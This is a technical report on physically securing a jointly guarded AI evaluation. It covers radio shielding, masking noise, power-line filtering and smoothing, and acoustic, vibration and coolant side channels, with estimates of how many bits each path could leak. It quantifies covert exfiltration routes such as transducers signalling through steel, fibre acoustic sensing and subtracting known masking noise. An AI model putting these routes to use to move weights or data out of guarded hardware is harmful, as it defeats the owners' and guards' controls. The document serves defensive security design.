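*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and security specialists. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft puts all systems with access to protected models in "Red Zones", which need radio shielding, dedicated power conditioning, and walls, floor and ceiling without gaps. It bans wireless devices, and it bans windows unless safety codes require them. Racks that process the protected weights also need enclosures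 that meet NSA 94-106.

The draft does not settle how much attenuation those racks need. Thiergart and colleagues list three open questions, which are whether to use the full NSA 94-106 specification or a reduced one, which TEMPEST zone applies to the building, and how to isolate shared power and cooling. They also cite TEMPEST/1-92 as the basis for the building's countermeasures, although, judging by its title, it sets laboratory tests for equipment. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is now prototyping mock data centres, which could supply some of the missing figures.

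Joint custody would require changing two of the draft's rules. The first lets the organisation's security chief certify the site, so a host would be certifying its own room to a rival. Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance self-certification gives. The second prohibits cameras and microphones in Red Zones, listing them among devices for collaborative work. Read literally, it would exclude the cameras that monitor the rack. The parties could instead have these cameras record to a sealed store inside the shield, which would also avoid running a camera cable through the wall.

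RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings of the same security level for running trained models. RAND's summary lists strict partitioning, one-way data links and formally verified protocols, and describes such centres as feasible with proven technology. The summary includes no requirement to limit emanations, so a party preparing a joint evaluation can't treat the label "secure inference data centre" as evidence of shielding.

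### How many decibels the secrets need

The Shannon–Hartley theorem can turn the leakage limits into a requirement for the room. Suppose tampered software sends a radio signal 1 MHz wide that, without shielding, would reach an antenna one metre away at 60 dB above the receiver's noise. The next table gives the most data the sender could leak in 24 hours. Every tenfold increase in distance weakens the signal by 20 dB.

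| Shielding | Distance to the antenna | Most bits in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 dB | 1 m | 86 gigabits |
| 80 dB | 1 m | 1.2 gigabits |
| 100 dB | 1 m | 12 megabits |
| 100 dB | 10 m | 120 kilobits |
| 100 dB | 100 m | 1,200 bits |

With the example leakage limit of 70 megabits for a large model's weights, 80 dB of shielding is too little, but 100 dB is enough. An adapter with a limit of 480 kilobits needs 100 dB and about ten metres of guarded space. The test items are harder to protect. Even with 100 dB of shielding and 100 metres of distance, leakage slightly exceeds the 900-bit limit, and an owner that can't let a single item leak needs about 11 dB more.

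The signal's starting strength is assumed, and the parties would have to measure it on their own rack. A real sender would also fall short of the theoretical maximum. Passive leakage is likely to be much weaker than a signal designed to escape, so a room with 80 or 100 dB of shielding may be adequate for the test items too if inspection can rule out deliberate signalling. Otherwise, the test owner should not rely on a shielded room alone.

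### A cheap enclosure for eight racks

MIRI sketches an enclosure that could be built around existing racks in a data centre. Sheet metal surrounds eight Nvidia racks on at least five sides, and metal sheets under the racks may be enough for the floor. More metal separates the racks from one another. Cables, water and air enter through conduits with at least two right-angled bends.

At the boundary, the inspecting side's equipment converts the data on each optical link to an electrical signal and back. A fibre from an untrusted server might otherwise carry a hidden signal at another wavelength or in the timing of its pulses. The converters cost hundreds of dollars each. A cluster that only runs models needs a handful, while one that trains them may need hundreds.

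MIRI estimates that the parts to shield the eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price at $4 million each. The 68 square metres of panels weigh about 534 kg and contain only $310 to $445 worth of steel. The power filters probably cost the most, and the range is wide because manufacturers now build them largely by hand to order. The estimate assumes production for AI clusters worldwide, so a one-off enclosure would cost more. It also leaves out guards and inspections, and taking ten racks apart to look for hidden hardware could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

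The design combines simpler openings with honeycomb meshes and masking noise rather than aiming for 100 dB of shielding. MIRI cites tests in which some existing enclosures reached that figure between 100 MHz and 10 GHz, but notes that AI racks need powerful airflow, heavy power cables and many optical links, all of which would require complex treatment. Bends in the ducts probably do little to block gigahertz radio waves, because a metal duct 30 cm wide carries waves above 0.5 GHz and they can reflect round a corner. The honeycomb therefore has to provide most of the shielding at these frequencies.

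Guards can copy the score from a screen, so an evaluation room, unlike a data centre, needs no optical link through the shield. Power and cooling still need large openings in it.

### What masking noise can add

Masking noise is a random radio signal that hides the leak. In the MIRI design, transmitters inside the enclosure aim noise at the racks, and a shielded receiver behind them checks for forbidden signals. The receiver can monitor during brief pauses in the noise, or it can subtract the noise, since the waveform is known. Ordinary radios have suppressed known noise by 39 dB by subtracting it.

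The calculation in MIRI divides the leak's attenuated power by the noise's full power. That suits a receiver on the same side of the metal as the noise transmitter, such as one hidden in a neighbouring rack. But for a host outside the enclosure, the wall weakens both the leak and the noise.

Suppose the unshielded leak is 60 dB above the receiver's own noise and the masking noise is 40 dB stronger than the leak. Behind an 80 dB wall, the leak arrives 20 dB below the receiver's noise and 40 dB below the masking noise, so masking lowers the leak's signal-to-noise ratio by about 20 dB. Behind a 120 dB wall, the masking noise arrives 20 dB below the receiver's noise and adds almost nothing. Masking therefore helps a mediocre shield much more than a good one. To benefit from both, the parties could build two metal shells and transmit the noise in the gap between them, so that both shells weaken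 the leak but only the outer one weakens the noise.

Anyone who knows the noise waveform can subtract it, so a host that supplied the generator could recover up to 39 dB with the technique the monitoring receiver uses. Each owner should therefore bring its own generator, with a random source that it alone controls. An eavesdropper with several antennas may also be able to separate the noise from a leak if they come from different points, so the noise sources should stand close to the rack. Radio masking does not hide slow magnetic fields or current in the power feed.

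### Distance, a host's room or the guests' enclosure

The parties can keep eavesdroppers at a distance, use a shielded room built by the host, or have the guests (the parties not hosting) bring an enclosure.

| | Distance and a guarded perimeter | Shielded room built by the host | Enclosure brought by the guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio attenuation | 40 dB at 100 m, compared with 1 m | Up to about 100 dB | 60 to 100 dB at 10 GHz in commercial racks |
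| Cost | Land and guards, little equipment | Construction, and much more if added to a finished building | Tens of thousands of dollars or more, plus transport |
| Cooling | No restriction | Large vents and chilled water are possible | The main difficulty |
| Trust | Guests must watch everything inside the perimeter | Guests must check walls they didn't build | Host must check a box it didn't build |

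Distance is the simplest option, but it can't replace a radio shield. To match a 100 dB wall, the eavesdropper would have to stay 100 kilometres away instead of one metre. Distance also does little to weaken signals that travel along cables and pipes, and guards would need to control whatever is buried or built within the perimeter. Distance is most useful against slowly changing magnetic fields, which metal blocks least effectively.

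A room built by the host can provide the most shielding for a large rack, but the host may have put an antenna inside the shield, where it could pick up signals before they are attenuated. The metal grid in the ceiling of the US embassy in Moscow would have worked just as well inside a shielded room. Guests should ask for the construction drawings and for bare metal surfaces, since wall coverings and raised floors could hide a sensor. The NSA specification already requires the contractor to supply diagrams of every stage of assembly and details of each penetration.

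Guests who bring their own enclosure can build and test it at home, and the host is never alone with it. Commercial enclosures exist, but as sold they provide too little power and cooling for this job. One made by the US company ETS-Lindgren stands on wheels, and the company's *5260 SRE (Shielded Rack Enclosure)* advertises up to 100 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz. ETS-Lindgren's *Test Enclosures 5260 SRE* (2026) lists a weight of 191 kg and a power feed of 120 volts and 30 amperes. That is 3.6 kW, about a third of what a server with eight accelerators can draw. The only cooling is an optional fan tray. The guests would have to order a larger power filter and a much larger vent, then measure the attenuation again, because each change adds or enlarges an opening.

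Ratings also vary with frequency, so a headline figure can overstate the protection at both ends of the range. ETS-Lindgren (2026) rates another shielded rack, the 5261, at "up to 80 dB", but the rating falls to 70 dB at 7 GHz, 60 dB at 10 GHz, and 50 dB for electric fields at 10 kHz. The specifications include no figure for magnetic fields.

The enclosure creates a new risk because it puts one party's metalwork within centimetres of the other party's hardware. A test owner could hide a probe in a door or panel, record the weights at close range and collect the recording when the enclosure is returned. Both sides should inspect the enclosure before use, and the guards should keep or destroy it afterwards, as they do the drives. Plain welded sheet metal is relatively easy to X-ray, but thick filters and double-walled doors have more hiding places.

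For a single server with eight accelerators, the strongest arrangement is a guest enclosure that both sides have inspected, placed in the middle of a large room with a guarded perimeter. Full-size AI racks can draw more than 100 kW each, so they need liquid cooling and a room-sized shield, which the host will usually have to build. A test owner with items it must keep secret should then consider running a smaller model, or a slower evaluation on fewer chips, so that the hardware fits in a box the owner can inspect.

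## Isolating the power supply

A shielded room still needs electricity, and the host can record the current at any point between the room and the street. The record shows when the hardware is working, how hard, and sometimes what kind of work it is doing. An ordinary power filter won't prevent this, because it blocks fast changes in the current and the workload causes mostly slow ones. To hide the slow changes, the parties have to smooth the load, or disconnect the cable and run the test from batteries.

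### What a recorder sees at the card and at the building feed

Current reaches a chip in several stages. The server's power supplies turn the building's alternating current into direct current, and regulators beside the chip lower the voltage. Each stage stores a little energy, which smooths out quick changes in demand. A server's power supply typically stores enough energy to run the server for ten or twenty milliseconds, so it can hide much of a change that lasts one millisecond but almost none of a change that lasts a second. Each step upstream also mixes in current drawn by more equipment.

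Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current at the card. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil that senses changing current, around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples a second. During the recordings, the card trained or ran one of 17 open language models, or did one of 25 other things, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. A classifier then labelled each trace as training, inference (running a trained model) or other work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen, compared with 55% for always giving the most common answer.

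The high sampling rate mattered very little, since the classifier was still right about 95% of the time at 38,000 samples a second. During inference, frequencies above 20 kHz held less than 0.5% of the signal's power, and the phases of the work differed most clearly below 200 Hz. The probe doesn't respond to changes slower than 34 Hz, so the experiment left out the slow rises and falls that travel most easily to the building feed.

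The 97% figure has a serious limitation for a joint evaluation, because the card only processed prompts in the inference traces, whereas a model under evaluation usually spends most of its time generating replies. The work also tested only one card, with the probe placed where guards would see it.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined what a meter on a whole facility could detect. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The paper simulated a facility in which one large job took 90% of the peak power and eight small ones shared the rest. Its detector follows the training rhythm as it drifts. With two readings a second, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, and wrongly flagged 1%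 of the recordings in which the large job was inference. With one reading a second, it found only 33% of the training runs.

These figures are predictions, because no one has yet tested the detector on a real facility. The simulated training load is based on published measurements, but the researchers had to design the inference load themselves and have not checked it against real traces. In both teams' tests, the detectors caught most but not all of the training disguised as inference.

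Neither team tried to recover weights or text. Simple counting suggests that a slow meter could not recover text. If a rack handles 64 items together and each pass takes 20 milliseconds, a meter that takes two readings a second gets one reading for every 1,600 tokens. A 12-bit reading then supplies less than 0.01 bits per token, while English text carries about three. The argument is weaker against a fast recorder on the cable just outside the room. A recorder that captured everything up to 10 kHz would get about six independent readings per token, and the test owner would have to rely on the power supplies and on noise to blur them. Weights look safer, since *BarraCUDA* needed far faster sampling even with a probe at the chip.

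The host may be able to monitor the hardware's power use from a socket on the same circuit, without a clamp on the cable that supplies it. In 2018 Islam and Ren described how one tenant of a shared data centre could follow its neighbours' power use from ripples in the supply voltage.

### What the load reveals about the test

Power measurements of AI inference suggest that an evaluation's start and finish would be the easiest facts to read from a power record. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) took ten power readings a second from a server with four Nvidia H100 GPUs running Llama-3 70B. The server drew about 420 watts when idle and levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts under load.

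The number of items mostly affects how long the run takes. When Vercellino and colleagues submitted all the prompts at once, power rose with the number of prompts up to about 325 prompts and then stopped rising, while the run kept getting longer. Doubling the maximum reply length roughly doubled the run time. A host that knows the server's speed can therefore use the run time to estimate the number of items multiplied by their average reply length. If the agreement specifies 1,000 items, the host can then estimate the average reply length.

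Power draw reveals less about prompt length than about reply length. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 405 recordings of inference on three types of data-centre GPU. Longer prompts raised the power only until the GPU reached its limit, after which the extra work caused delay instead. Reply length affects the timing of the power pattern. When a server keeps a fixed number of requests in progress, they tend to start and finish together, so the power repeats with a period close to the time one reply takes. With 1,000-token replies at 20 milliseconds per token, the pattern would repeat about every 20 seconds, which is slow enough for even a cheap meter to follow.

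How items arrive matters more than any of these. Wang and colleagues found that sparse or bursty arrivals widened the range of the power readings from about 20 watts to 1,100 watts, because the GPU fell idle between requests. A test owner that feeds the rack from a full queue therefore reveals much less than one that sends items one at a time.

A slow power record of a dense model shows little sign of the subject matter. Vercellino and colleagues ran 1,000 coding requests and then 1,000 conversation prompts, and the power profiles looked much alike. They weren't looking for differences, so a recogniser trained to tell the two apart might do better. Mixture-of-experts models may reveal more. *From Servers to Sites* reproduced the power of dense models closely from the number of requests in progress, but did much worse on two mixture-of-experts models. It attributes the unexplained variation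 to the routing of tokens to experts, which depends on the text. If that is right, even four readings a second carry some information about the items, although the paper did not try to extract any.

All of these readings came from sensors inside the servers. A meter on the rack's supply should show much the same slow pattern, since the power supplies can't absorb it, but this is an inference. Wang and colleagues leave server and facility measurements to future work.

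Other equipment in the building hides some of the pattern. In a simulated hall of 240 servers with separate streams of requests, *From Servers to Sites* found that the relative variation in power draw (the standard deviation divided by the average) fell from 0.583 for one server to 0.127 for the site. A joint evaluation can't count on the same benefit, because GPUs that share one model draw more or less power at the same time, so their swings add up instead of cancelling. The host can also switch off its other equipment, or put the recorder on the circuit that feeds only the evaluation room.

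| Position of the recorder | What it could learn | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cable at the graphics card | Whether the card is training, running a model or doing other work | Measured on one card, without reply generation |
| Supply to the rack | Start and finish, total work, typical reply length | Inferred from sensors inside servers |
| Building feed | Start and finish of large jobs, and the one-second rhythm of training | Simulated |

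### Why a line filter leaves the pattern intact

A line filter combines inductors, which resist quick changes in current, with capacitors, which give fast signals a short path back to their source. A filter with one inductor L and one capacitor C lets through frequencies up to about

f_c = 1 / (2π · √(L · C))

Above that cutoff, attenuation grows by about 40 dB for each tenfold increase in frequency, so a filter with a 10 kHz cutoff weakens a 1 MHz signal by roughly 80 dB. Manufacturers chain several stages to get more attenuation. The range below the cutoff is the passband.

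A power-line filter has to let through the mains frequency, 50 or 60 Hz. According to MIRI, its passband extends to at least ten times that frequency, because a tighter filter would waste too much power, and commercial TEMPEST filters typically let through signals in the kilohertz range.

Even an ideal filter couldn't remove the workload's pattern, because the pattern is part of the mains current. For a load that draws current in step with the voltage,

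I(t) = √2 · (P(t) / V) · sin(2π · 50 · t)

The current a rack draws varies with the power it is using. If that power rises and falls once a second, the current from a 50 Hz supply also contains components at 49 Hz and 51 Hz. A filter that passes the 50 Hz current also passes these components. Supplying the room with direct current doesn't help either, because the filter must then pass frequencies from zero upwards, including the 1 Hz variation.

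MIRI calculates that a deliberate sender could transmit up to 10 kilobits a second over each cable with a 10 kHz passband when signal and noise are equally strong, and about 67 kilobits a second when the signal is 20 dB stronger. For a group of eight racks with 64 power cables, these theoretical limits total 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits a second. *PowerHammer* reached only a tenth of the lower per-cable limit on a computer's own cable, though without a hidden transmitter.

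Those rates far exceed the example leakage limits. At 10 kilobits a second, the whole test in rewritten form would leak in about ten seconds. Over 24 hours, the same cable would leak 864 megabits, more than 12 times the 70-megabit limit for a large model's weights. To stay within that limit, the signal must be about 12 dB below the noise across the passband. It must be about 61 dB below the noise to leak no more than 900 bits of the test, and about 71 dB below if the owner can't lose a single item.

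MIRI would also put masking noise on each power cable, and expects this to cut the cable's capacity to tens of bits a second. That would protect large weights well but not the test items, for which even one bit a second is too much.

The room still needs filters to block the fast signals that any recovery of weights depends on, and to stop the power cable from acting as an antenna for radio signals picked up inside the shield. The builder should mount them in the shield wall, so that the filtered cable outside never runs beside the unfiltered one inside, and should filter the neutral wire as well as the live ones. MIRI suggests casting the filter's electronics in clear resin with reflective particles to make tampering visible. The guards can record the arrangement of the particles and check later that it hasn't changed.

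### Smoothing the load or cutting the cable

A double-conversion supply, a common type of backup supply in data centres, converts the incoming alternating current to direct current and then back to alternating current for the servers. This breaks the direct electrical path, so fast signals from the rack are much weaker when they reach the incoming line. The slow pattern of power use still reaches the line because the supply has to draw as much power as it delivers, plus its losses. In normal operation its battery is fully charged and supplies none of that power.

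The parties can put that battery, or a separate one, to work as a buffer. A controller holds the draw from the building at a constant level P₀, while the store makes up the difference from the rack's demand P. The running shortfall is

E(t) = ∫ (P − P₀) dt

and the store's capacity has to exceed the gap between the highest and lowest values that E reaches during the evaluation. Suppose a rack swings between 60 and 120 kilowatts, and the controller draws a steady 90. If each level lasts half a second, the store needs only about 4 watt-hours. If each lasts ten minutes, it needs 5 kilowatt-hours. A wrong estimate of the average is costlier. Setting the draw 5 kilowatts too low for eight hours drains 40 kilowatt-hours, and a controller that corrects the error halfway through gives the host new information.

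Kimpson and colleagues note that smoothing doesn't slow the computation, but it needs electronics rated for the full swing and an energy store that can withstand charging and discharging at every step of the workload. Each cycle loses some energy. Operators may install such equipment anyway, since grid companies dislike large swings in demand. The controller's precision limits how well smoothing hides the signal. A controller that lets through 1% of each swing reduces the signal by 40 dB. That may be enough for the weight owner, but the test owner's protection would still depend on how noisy the building's supply is.

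A dummy load can also keep the power draw constant, without storing energy. A bank of resistors inside the room draws whatever power the rack isn't using, so that the total stays at, say, 120 kilowatts. If the rack averages 90 kilowatts, the resistors waste 240 kilowatt-hours in eight hours. But the heat leaving the room also stays constant, which neither a buffer nor a battery achieves. The resistors have to respond as fast as the rack's draw changes, or short spikes will still leak out.

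Careful scheduling gives cheaper but cruder protection. When a GPU is at its power limit, extra work takes more time but doesn't raise the power draw, so the parties can keep the queue full, then run harmless filler items until an agreed finishing time. This hides the total run time and most of the gaps. It doesn't stop tampered software from deliberately slowing the chips, so it protects only against passive leakage.

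The most thorough remedy is to disconnect the supply. The parties charge batteries inside the room, then unplug the cable and leave a gap that the guards can watch. A rack that draws 120 kilowatts uses 960 kilowatt-hours in eight hours. If conversion loses 10% of the energy and the operators use only 80% of the batteries' capacity, the batteries must hold about 1,300 kilowatt-hours. At 100 to 150 watt-hours per kilogram for a complete lithium system, they would weigh roughly 9 to 13 tonnes. A 24-hour run would need three times as much. A single server with eight accelerators, drawing 10 kilowatts, would use 80 kilowatt-hours in eight hours, about the capacity of a large electric car's battery.

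Batteries on that scale are a fire hazard in a sealed room, and fire rules may require a separate compartment, which must also be inside the shield and under guard. Batteries also leave three smaller leaks. First, the heat still has to leave the room, so a host that supplies the cooling can still follow the load, but more slowly. Second, the host can calculate total consumption from the energy needed to recharge the batteries. Measuring it to the nearest 0.1 kilowatt-hour out of 960 reveals about 13 bits, and the guards can prevent this by draining the batteries to a fixed level before anyone reconnects them. Third, most large batteries contain management electronics that log the current, and the guards should destroy those logs along with the drives.

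| Remedy | Fast signals | Slow workload pattern | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line filter | Blocked | Passes | Leaves a passband of several kilohertz |
| Double-conversion supply | Weakened | Passes | Draws whatever the rack draws |
| Storage with a constant draw | Need a filter as well | Greatly reduced | Depends on the controller's precision |
| Constant dummy load | Need a filter as well | Greatly reduced | Wasted energy and extra heat |
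| Batteries with the cable removed | No path by cable | No path by cable | Weight, fire risk and limited running time |

To protect a large model's weights, filters combined with either added noise or energy storage that smooths the power draw should be enough, provided the parties measure the result. Batteries are justified for protecting the test items when the evaluation fits on one server. On a full rack, the test owner would probably have to combine filters, energy storage and a dummy load, and accept that the remaining leakage depends on equipment the owner has tested only once or twice.

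### Deciding who holds the power record

The parties may also want a power record for themselves. During the evaluation, someone could use the rack for work outside the agreement, such as training the model on the test items. Software can report what the chips are doing, but as Gargiulo and Kulp note, whoever controls that software can forge the readings or replay old ones. A separate probe on the cable doesn't depend on that software, so its readings are good evidence that the agreed workload ran, although they measure the same current that one party wants to hide from the host.

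That evidence can survive smoothing. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the store and the accelerators, where the load has not yet been smoothed. A meter on the store would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the workload. A joint evaluation can therefore show the host a flat load and keep the record of the real load inside the shield.

It is harder to decide how much of the record should leave the room. As with a cap on network traffic, the record's size is a safe upper limit on how much information it can leak. The table gives the sizes of 24-hour records, with 12 bits per reading unless stated otherwise.

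| What the parties release | Size | What it can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, to one part in 9,600 | 13 bits | The rough amount of work |
| One 9-bit reading every 15 minutes | 864 bits | When the hardware was busy |
| Two readings a second | 2.1 megabits | Whether the load has the rhythm of training |
| 38,000 readings a second | 39 gigabits | The kind of work in each five-second stretch |
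| One yes-or-no result every five minutes | 288 bits | Whether a detector inside the room found training |
| One yes-or-no result for the whole run | 1 bit | The same, without the timing |

A record that fits the test owner's example limit of 900 bits is too coarse to reveal training. One detailed enough to reveal it takes 2.1 megabits, about 2,000 times the limit. Most of those bits would describe nothing secret, but the test owner could not prove that tampered software hadn't used them to carry secrets. Records with the highest sampling rates also threaten the weight owner, because Maia and colleagues recovered network architectures from magnetic recordings sampled at a similar rate.

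The solution is to analyse the record inside the room and release only the result. Two readings a second come to 172,800 numbers a day, which a simple computer can process, and both sides can inspect such a computer far more thoroughly than a rack of accelerators. The parties should choose a single result for the whole run, because with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute window, an honest evaluation would trigger about three alarms in 24 hours. Kimpson and colleagues also describe a test that combines the windows, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

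An evaluation may cause more false alarms than those simulations suggest. The researchers warn that bulk evaluation can produce a cycle like that of training. Their detector searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. If a server takes 20 milliseconds a token and finishes its replies in step, replies of about 30 to 170 tokens would produce a rhythm in that range, and short factual answers might be that long. The parties should therefore rehearse with harmless items of similar length and set the detector's threshold from the rehearsal.

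They can also compare the real run with the rehearsal. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a server's average power from the model's size, the number of requests in progress and their length, with a median error of 2.7%. If a much smaller model replaced the agreed one, the difference from the rehearsal would probably be noticeable, but a slightly altered model would not stand out. Total energy is even weaker evidence. Kimpson and colleagues say it puts only a loose upper limit on hidden computation when the operator is trying to deceive.

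The safest place for the detailed record is a sealed recorder that both sides have inspected, kept inside the shield under the same guard as the drives. The host should not hold the record, because the smoothing equipment exists to prevent the host from obtaining it. If the detector reports training, the parties will want to look at the detailed readings, so they need to agree beforehand who may examine them and should require that the examination take place inside the room. Once both sides have accepted the score, the guards can destroy the recorder.

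## Blocking sound, vibration and signals in cooling water

A rack running on batteries in a shielded room still makes noise, shakes the floor and warms its cooling water. In ordinary hardware, these effects reveal the workload and perhaps the model's architecture. No known experiment has recovered weights or text from a graphics card's sound. Hidden hardware is much more dangerous because a purpose-built transducer, which turns electrical signals into vibration, can send megabits per second through a steel plate.

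### Why a computer hums

Current in a coil creates a magnetic field that pushes on the coil's own windings, with a force proportional to the square of the current. If a steady current I₀ carries a small ripple i at frequency f, the force is

F ∝ (I₀ + i · sin 2πft)² ≈ I₀² + 2 · I₀ · i · sin 2πft

The windings therefore vibrate at the ripple's frequency. Many ceramic capacitors also change shape slightly as the voltage across them varies, which flexes the circuit board. The regulators that feed a chip contain both kinds of part, so the sound they make changes with the chip's power demand.

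*RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (Genkin, Shamir and Tromer, 2014) reports that common microphones pick up frequencies below 20 kHz, and ultrasound microphones up to a few hundred kilohertz. A graphics card running at 2,565 MHz completes about 128,000 clock ticks during one cycle of a 20 kHz tone, so a sound recording can show layers and passes through a model but not single multiplications. The recording is still enough to follow the workload, because nearly all the variation in an accelerator's power draw during inference is below 20 kHz.

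### Recovering an encryption key with a microphone

Genkin and colleagues recovered full 4096-bit RSA keys from several laptop models, each within an hour, using either a mobile phone beside the laptop or a more sensitive microphone four metres away. The laptops were running GnuPG, a common encryption program, and had to decrypt messages the researchers had chosen.

An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers. The researchers built each message so that the next unknown bit of one prime determined what kind of number the laptop multiplied by, thousands of times in a row. The two cases sounded slightly different, so the recording revealed the bit. After recovering about 1,000 bits, they could calculate the rest of the key.

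An eavesdropper can't exploit a model's weights in the same way. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights takes 20 milliseconds per pass. A recording of frequencies up to 20 kHz contains about 800 independent readings per pass, so each reading blends about 88 million weights. A test owner can choose the inputs, as the researchers chose their messages, but no input would make one weight determine the sound of a whole pass. Even at 1,000 bits an hour, extracting all 560 gigabits of weights would take more than 60,000 years.

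The main protection for the test items is that the model reads each one only once, in a batch with others. Their size doesn't protect them. With 64 items in the batch, a 20 kHz recording contains about 12 samples per token, enough in principle to carry the text if noise doesn't hide it.

### What graphics cards and fans reveal

Arefin and Serwadda (2024), in *Music to My Ears*, recorded an RTX 2060 Super graphics card with a small microphone that covers 100 Hz to 80 kHz, placed in front of a 3D-printed reflector. They trained a classifier to recognise ten well-known image networks from the sound. On their poster, they report 85.5% accuracy at 10 cm and 49% at 120 cm, against 10% for guessing. The classifier named the right family 42% of the time when the card ran a variant that was not in the training data.

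These results are much weaker than what researchers have achieved with radio, since the classifier only picked from a list of known designs. But radio shielding doesn't necessarily stop sound, so a weight owner that wants to hide its model's architecture needs to guard against both.

Fans are louder than coils. Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Some Like It Loud*, studied an attacker who rents space in a shared data centre and wants to overload its power supply. The attacker puts microphones on its own racks to find out when its neighbours are drawing the most power, then adds its own load. This works because servers that use more power produce more heat, which makes their fans speed up. Each fan gives off a tone at

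f = (RPM / 60) × number of blades

so a six-blade fan at 4,000 revolutions a minute hums at 400 Hz.

In a quiet laboratory with four servers, Islam and colleagues found that noise energy (squared sound amplitude summed over ten seconds) rose with the 6.8th power of electrical power, so a 10% increase in electrical power nearly doubled it.

Changes were harder to detect in a working data centre, where air conditioning drowned out the servers until the researchers filtered out frequencies below 200 Hz. Raising the power of a rack of 20 servers from 2.8 to 4 kilowatts then multiplied the noise energy by 1.7, whereas the laboratory formula predicts a factor of about 11. With four microphones, the attacker detected 54% of the opportunities for an overload, and 48% of its attacks succeeded. This was far better than chance, since opportunities existed only 6.7% of the time. However, loudspeakers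 playing recorded server noise stood in for two of the three neighbours, and the researchers calculated these rates for a simulated year made by shuffling half-hour pieces of a single day's recording.

Fans react to temperature, so they lag behind the load, by about 60 seconds for the largest jump in power, from 230 to 845 watts. A listener can therefore tell from fan noise when an evaluation starts and finishes and roughly how hard the rack is working, but can't make out individual tokens. Islam and colleagues put the usual range at a few metres, or slightly over ten at most. A jointly guarded rack might be easier to follow than the servers in their experiment because no other machines may be running near it.

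Tampered software could also signal through the fans by varying the load. At one bit a minute, it would send 1,440 bits in 24 hours, well over the test owner's example limit of 900. Running all the fans at a fixed high speed would remove this signal but use some extra electricity and add some wear.

### Paths through the floor, pipes and coolant

Vibration passes into the floor through the rack's feet and into the pipes through their couplings. The host can attach sensors to the floor or the pipes outside the guarded room.

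A host can also use an optical fibre as a microphone. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument sends laser pulses down a fibre and measures the light that tiny imperfections scatter back. Vibration stretches the fibre and changes that light, and the time the light takes to return shows where along the fibre the vibration occurred. MIRI notes that the method works over kilometres and that one commercial instrument records vibrations up to 50 kHz. The fibre is less than a millimetre thick, so a host could hide it in a floor slab or a pipe's insulation. It needs no electronics in the room, so a search for radio bugs would miss it.

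MIRI infers from a 2026 experiment that a sound source in air two metres from the fibre would produce a signal about 25 dB above the noise. At that level, a 50 kHz band could carry at most about 415 kilobits a second. MIRI expects a sender that touches the fibre to avoid about 30 dB of loss, and optimised hardware to reach megabits a second.

The next table gives rates that MIRI collected from experiments with purpose-built transducers. These rates are evidence about deliberate signalling by someone who has hidden hardware in the rack, not about passive leakage. The transfer times assume 2.55 megabits for the test and 560 gigabits for the weights.

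| Path | Rate | Test items | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, 0.7 m | 800 kbit/s | 3 seconds | 8 days |
| Air, 6 m | 180 kbit/s | 14 seconds | 36 days |
| 63.5 mm of steel | 17.37 Mbit/s | 0.15 seconds | 9 hours |
| 50 mm of aluminium | 2 Mbit/s | 1.3 seconds | 3 days |
| Layers of steel, water and steel | 4 Mbit/s | 0.6 seconds | 39 hours |
| Two 5 mm steel plates with 100 mm of fluid between them | 19.2 kbit/s | 2 minutes | 11 months |

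The tests through solid metal used clean, flat surfaces with gel between the transducer and the metal. A signal passing through bolts, rack feet and pipe bends would probably be weaker. The steel-water-steel test sent sound across the layers rather than along a pipe, and MIRI found few strong studies of sound travelling down a water column. The table is therefore most relevant to a transducer pressed against the enclosure wall, with a receiver on the other side.

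Cooling water also carries electrical signals. In MIRI's example, a column of treated water two metres long and one square centimetre in cross-section has a resistance of about 20 megaohms. A sensitive receiver can still read the voltage at the far end because it draws almost no current. MIRI estimates a capacity of about 1.5 megabits a second, although its own inputs give about 1.1.

Even that may be too high, because the estimate uses a bandwidth of 100 kHz, which requires a stray capacitance of less than 0.1 picofarads between the water and nearby grounded metal. A two-metre hose could easily have 50 picofarads, and the signal would then start to weaken above about 160 Hz. MIRI says it has not independently verified the figure and that more capacitance would lower it. Still, one kilobit a second would be far too much for the test owner.

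The water's temperature is a slower signal. At a flow of two litres a second, a rack that swings between 60 and 120 kilowatts warms the water by 7 to 14°C, so the host can track the load with a thermometer on the return pipe. MIRI leaves heat out of its defences because heat carries so little data, but a test owner with a limit of 90 bits can't ignore it.

### Separating the rack from the building

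Sound passes poorly between air and metal, so an air gap around the rack blocks most ultrasound. MIRI estimates that a single metal panel takes off 88 dB. The figure is for ultrasound and does not apply to fan noise. For audible sound, engineers use a rule of thumb based on the panel's mass per square metre, m:

Loss in dB ≈ 20 · log₁₀(f · m) − 47

A 1 mm steel sheet weighs about 7.85 kg per square metre, so it reduces sound by 31 dB at 1 kHz but only 11 dB at 100 Hz. A 15 cm concrete wall reduces sound by roughly 40 dB at 100 Hz. The parties should therefore rely on heavy walls to contain fan noise, even if they have a metal enclosure.

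Gaps use up floor space, but they also let guards see all round the rack. The remaining contact is through the feet, which need vibration mounts. A rack on springs has a natural frequency f₀ that depends on how far its weight compresses them. With 10 mm of compression, f₀ is about 5 Hz. Well above f₀, the fraction of the vibration that reaches the floor is

T = 1 / ((f / f₀)² − 1)

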